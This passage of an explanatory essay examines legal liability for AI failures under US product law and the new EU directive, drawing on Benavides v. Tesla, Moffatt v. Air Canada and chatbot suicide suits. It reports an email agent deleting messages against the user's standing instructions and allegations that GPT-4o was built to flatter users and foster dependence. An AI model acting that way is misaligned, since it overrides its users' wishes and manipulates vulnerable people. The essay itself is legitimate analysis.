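Salle and colleagues explicitly told models to keep the user's rules when summarising, but the models still dropped them. Wang and colleagues had more success with a separate small model that reads each user message, keeps a list of standing rules and attaches it to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules in their three main tests, while the ordinary summarisers kept 17% on average.

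Even if an agent keeps an instruction, it may not obey it. In Wang and colleagues' test inbox, delete commands ran without a separate approval step. Software that held every deletion until the user pressed a button would have protected the emails whether the agent had lost the instruction or ignored it.

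## Who is held at fault, and whether the cause matters in law

Under product liability law, the rules on when a maker must pay for harm its product causes, the technical cause of a failure often doesn't matter. The injured person generally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to identify the technical cause, such as whether an agent that deleted emails lost an instruction or ignored it. However, the kind of defect affects what the person must prove, and the cause can determine which company finally pays.

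### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own design, such as one car with a badly fitted brake hose. A design defect is part of the design itself, so every item has it. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning about a danger users would not otherwise know.

Florida's courts use two tests for a design defect, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in an appeal. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product is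 not reasonably safe without that design.

No statute matches these defects to the technical causes of AI failures, but the likely matches are as follows.

| Technical failure | Likely defect | What the claimant would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Design | A better objective |
| Perception, in one item with a faulty sensor | Manufacturing | The difference between that item and the others |
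| Perception, in every item | Design | A better sensor or better software |
| Robustness | Design, or warning if the maker kept quiet about a limit | Wider testing, a block on unsuitable uses, or a clear warning |
| Data | Disputed | Better examples, or a departure from the intended design |
| Assurance | Design or warning | A better way to monitor or stop the system |

The health score is a good example of a wrong objective that is a design defect. Every copy of the program predicted cost, and researchers in effect built the alternative design when they retrained it to predict both cost and health.

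### Is bad training data a manufacturing defect?

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and that experts had not yet worked out how to classify them.

Training resembles manufacturing in some ways. A developer decides what a model should recognise and trains it on examples, but the resulting model may differ from what the developer intended, much as a contaminated ingredient can spoil a batch of medicine. Classifying such a failure as a manufacturing defect would help injured people, because they would only have to show that the product departed from its design, without proposing a better one.

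A manufacturing defect is hard to show in an AI product because every customer usually gets the same trained model. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) limits manufacturing defects to errors in making a specific item, not faults throughout a product line. The court rejected the plaintiffs' manufacturing claim because they had no evidence that this car's Autopilot differed from what Tesla intended.

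The court's distinction is sensible. If "intended design" meant whatever the maker hoped the product would do, almost any malfunction would be a manufacturing defect, just as the incident database's broad definition made almost any malfunction a specification failure. The contaminated-batch argument would be stronger if a company had a written standard for its training data and one release failed to meet it, because a court could then compare the release with a written design.

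### The dog mess under the design tests

A lawsuit over the robot vacuum that spread a puppy's mess through a house in 2016 would be small, but the case shows how much the date of manufacture matters. The table compares that robot with one made without a waste detector in 2022, when iRobot already sold a model with one. The table applies Florida's tests only as an illustration, because the owner lived in Arkansas, which has its own law.

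| Question | Robot made by 2016 | Robot made in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Probably, since owners had reported it by 2014 | Yes |
| Would an ordinary buyer expect the robot to avoid the mess? | Probably not | Perhaps, depending on its price and advertising |
| Was there a reasonable alternative design? | No proven detector, though a simpler precaution might qualify | Yes, if the detector's cost was reasonable |

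Foreseeability is easy to show, because iRobot admitted in 2016 that such accidents were common and must have known about them for some time. An alternative design is harder to show, because the detector iRobot was considering was not yet a working product.

The later detector would not change this answer, because Florida's statute requires courts to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. A claimant in 2016 would do better to argue for a simpler measure, such as a warning not to run the robot unattended in a home with a pet. That argument might also fail, because in Florida a customer who hasn't read a warning usually can't blame its wording for the harm.

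A claimant suing over the 2022 robot could point to a detector already on sale, but would still have to show that leaving it out made the robot unreasonably unsafe. Suppose, using invented figures, that a camera and detector add $100 to the price, the robot lasts five years, and each mess costs the owner $400. A perfect detector is then worth its cost if the owner would otherwise have more than one such accident every 20 years. A household with a puppy might reach that rate, but most households would not. If the robot already has a camera and the detector is only software costing $5 a machine, the threshold falls to one accident every 400 years. A claim would therefore probably be much stronger against the maker of a robot that already had a camera.

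The technical diagnosis affects this claim too. The 2016 robot needed two repairs, so if a claimant had proposed only the detector, that design would not have protected the rug.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph. He was reaching for a phone he had dropped when the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

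The Tesla had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, which is evidence against a perception failure, but it gave no warning and never applied its emergency brakes. A rule may have kept the car from reacting, because pressing the accelerator overrode part of Autopilot. The two sides disagreed about whether it also disabled emergency braking, but the plaintiffs had other arguments that did not depend on the answer. According to the Chamber's brief, they proposed three alternative designs, each addressing a different cause.

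| Alternative design | What it would have changed | Closest technical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved areas | Autopilot would not have worked on that road | Robustness |
| A camera watching the driver | The car could have noticed that McGee was looking down | Assurance |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car would have braked for the SUV | Specification or perception |

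Tesla's existing check on driver attention was weak. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla treated hands on the steering wheel as a sign of attention, and detected them by measuring the turning force on the wheel. Some owners defeated the check by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash.

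The Chamber argues that none of the three alternatives was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions. This risk is a reasonable objection to braking, and Uber gave a similar reason for its own software's delay. It is a weaker objection to geofencing. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. The car already capped Autopilot's speed at 45 mph on other roads, so it could evidently distinguish them well enough to apply a different rule.

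Causation was harder for the plaintiffs to show. Their own experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. A strict counterfactual test would leave the question open, but Florida law allows an injury to have several causes, and the court only needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor. The experts' opinion that Autopilot had made drivers complacent was enough for the court to send the design claim to a jury.

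The warning claim also went to trial. Tesla argued that everybody knows the danger of not watching the road. The court answered that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, which was not obvious given the product's name and Tesla's publicity. McGee had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot". The car's on-screen messages told drivers to pay attention without mentioning injury or death, so the court treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both, but an expert for the plaintiffs said it was hard to reach on the car's touchscreen.

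In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. CBT News reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the $42.6 million in compensatory damages was Tesla's 33% share, the full loss was about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed and was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict in November 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The Chamber adds that such verdicts discourage companies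 from offering safety technology at all. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

### A driver, an airline and two chatbot makers

Uber's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted for the fatal crash in Tempe. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The criminal case concerned what Vasquez did behind the wheel, so it never tested Uber's prediction software or braking rules. Someone who knew only the court outcome would attribute the death to human inattention.

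In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the technical cause made no difference. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. A tribunal in British Columbia held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so nobody established whether it had poor source material, misread an accurate page or followed a bad instruction.

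Moffatt had lost money through wrong information, so he did not need to show a product defect. The American suits over chatbots and suicide depend partly on product liability. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

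The distinction between expression and design could affect how lawyers describe a failure. A claim that a chatbot said something terrible sounds like a complaint about expression, while a claim that the company rewarded the model for keeping children talking describes a design. A specification failure therefore suits a product claim unusually well, if the claimant can get evidence of what the company rewarded.

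The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company designed GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering update, to foster dependence, and that it failed to warn users. In November 2025 OpenAI denied causing the death and blamed misuse of ChatGPT, much as Tesla had blamed its customer. A trial could make public documents about GPT-4o's training rewards that outsiders have never seen, but the flattery in the April update alone would not explain conversations that took place over many months.

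### The new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, reduces how much an injured person has to know about the cause. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. The directive has no separate tests for manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant doesn't have to show that anybody was careless.

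Under the directive, software now counts as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers death, injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A deleted private inbox could therefore qualify, but bad advice that only costs somebody money does not. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the example of a poor career tip from a language model, and Moffatt's claim would fail for the same reason. The directive covers damage to a rug but not to the defective robot that caused it, which is the reverse of iRobot's pet-waste promise.

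Makers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within their control. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government reasons that these makers can still prevent defects after the product leaves the factory. If a software release caused its cars to pass school buses, a company in Waymo's position could not defend itself by arguing that the cars were safe when new.

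Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. A better later version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. This would protect the maker of the 2016 vacuum here, as in Florida. An old product may still fall under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies or updates it after the start date, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

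The largest change for cases like these concerns evidence. A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect in these situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
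- It obviously malfunctioned in ordinary circumstances or during reasonably foreseeable use.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also cover whether the defect caused the harm, and a defendant can rebut any of them.

If the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair in South Korea had been a new model sold in the EU in 2027, its owner could argue that swallowing her hair was an obvious malfunction, since it is foreseeable that people will lie on floors. If the court agreed, the maker would have to show that the machine was not defective, and she would not have to show whether the cause was a bad objective, a misread sensor, an untested situation or poor training examples.

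How easily people can use these presumptions will vary by country. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found that Finland and Sweden were proposing to drop the word "excessive" from the difficulty test. Germany's parliament went further by letting courts order disclosure from suppliers and other third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). But an outside supplier's failure to disclose does not create a presumption against the maker.

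German experts had disagreed about how far disclosure should go. At a hearing in April, a consumer group asked for a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, saw little need for one. He argued that the prospect of a court order would already encourage companies to show documents that might deter a hopeless claim (Deutscher Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026). This is persuasive for documents that help the company's defence, but less so for logs that show it was at fault.

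At least four of the 27 member states had passed the necessary laws by early December 2026. Lanphear and colleagues listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in September, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia in early November, although Lithuania's parliament had adopted an act in June that takes effect on 9 December. Others may have finished since. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

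### Does the technical cause matter?

An injured person's lawyer could reasonably ignore most of the categories used in the earlier cases. The European definition of a defect doesn't mention them, the tribunal in Moffatt's case reached its decision without them, and the jury in *Benavides* could hold Tesla responsible without knowing why the emergency brakes never came on. Companies also hold most of the evidence, so if victims had to identify the cause to claim, the makers that kept the fewest logs and published the least would benefit. David Vladeck, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that makers of driverless cars should pay even for crashes that nobody can explain.

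This argument is convincing about the victim's first claim, but it doesn't settle who finally pays. If a company builds robot vacuums with another firm's waste detector and one of them ruins a rug, the directive lets the owner claim from the vacuum's maker whichever part was at fault. If the detector missed the waste, its supplier may be liable too, and the vacuum's maker may recover the money from that supplier. The supplier has a good defence, though, if the detector reported the waste and the vacuum's own rules sent the vacuum through it anyway. A log of what the detector reported before contact would settle the dispute between the two companies.

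It is less clear whether a firm that supplied bad training pictures is liable. The directive makes suppliers of defective components liable. A component can be intangible, but it must be part of the product or connected to it. A trained detector doesn't normally contain the pictures it learned from, so the detector's maker might have to rely on its contract with the data supplier.

Responsibility for chatbots is divided in a similar way. Hoffmann describes an insurance company that runs a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the customers are the users. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice because of the insurer's instructions, retraining the model would be an expensive way for OpenAI to fix the insurer's mistake. According to Computer Weekly, a company that retrains a model on its own data may become its legal manufacturer.

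The two legal systems also differ in how the user's part in the harm affects what the maker pays. In *Benavides*, Tesla's compensatory damages were $42.6 million, reflecting its third of the blame. Under the directive, a maker owes the injured person the full amount, which would be about $129 million on the same figures, even if a third party such as McGee helped to cause the harm. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from him. Courts may reduce the amount only if the injured person was also at fault.

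In the United States the cause matters even to the victim, because the risk-utility test requires the claimant to propose an alternative design. A claimant who misdiagnoses the failure may propose one that would have caused the same harm. For example, geofencing would not have helped if Tesla's only fault had been a braking rule, and a better camera would not have fixed the health score.

### Duties to investigate

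*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* found that only a few of its 202 privacy and ethics incidents led to legal action or corrective measures. When there is a lawsuit, a settlement such as Character.AI's can end it before anyone has established the cause in public.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law on the safety of AI systems, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities, even if nobody sues. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning about the incident, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

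That last requirement would protect some of the evidence that was missing in earlier cases, which made them hard to diagnose. But Article 73 does not require providers to test their repairs one at a time, so a company could still release several changes together, as Waymo did, without learning which ones worked.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 would not cover most of the products in these cases anyway. An ordinary robot vacuum or general chatbot is not usually high-risk, and cars come under separate vehicle legislation. Software that screens job applicants would normally qualify, and so might a health score if a European public health service used it to allocate care.

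Since August 2025, a different part of the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the leading chatbots, to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and to file a notice when they recall a vehicle. The notice can omit the cause of the defect, as Cruise's did.
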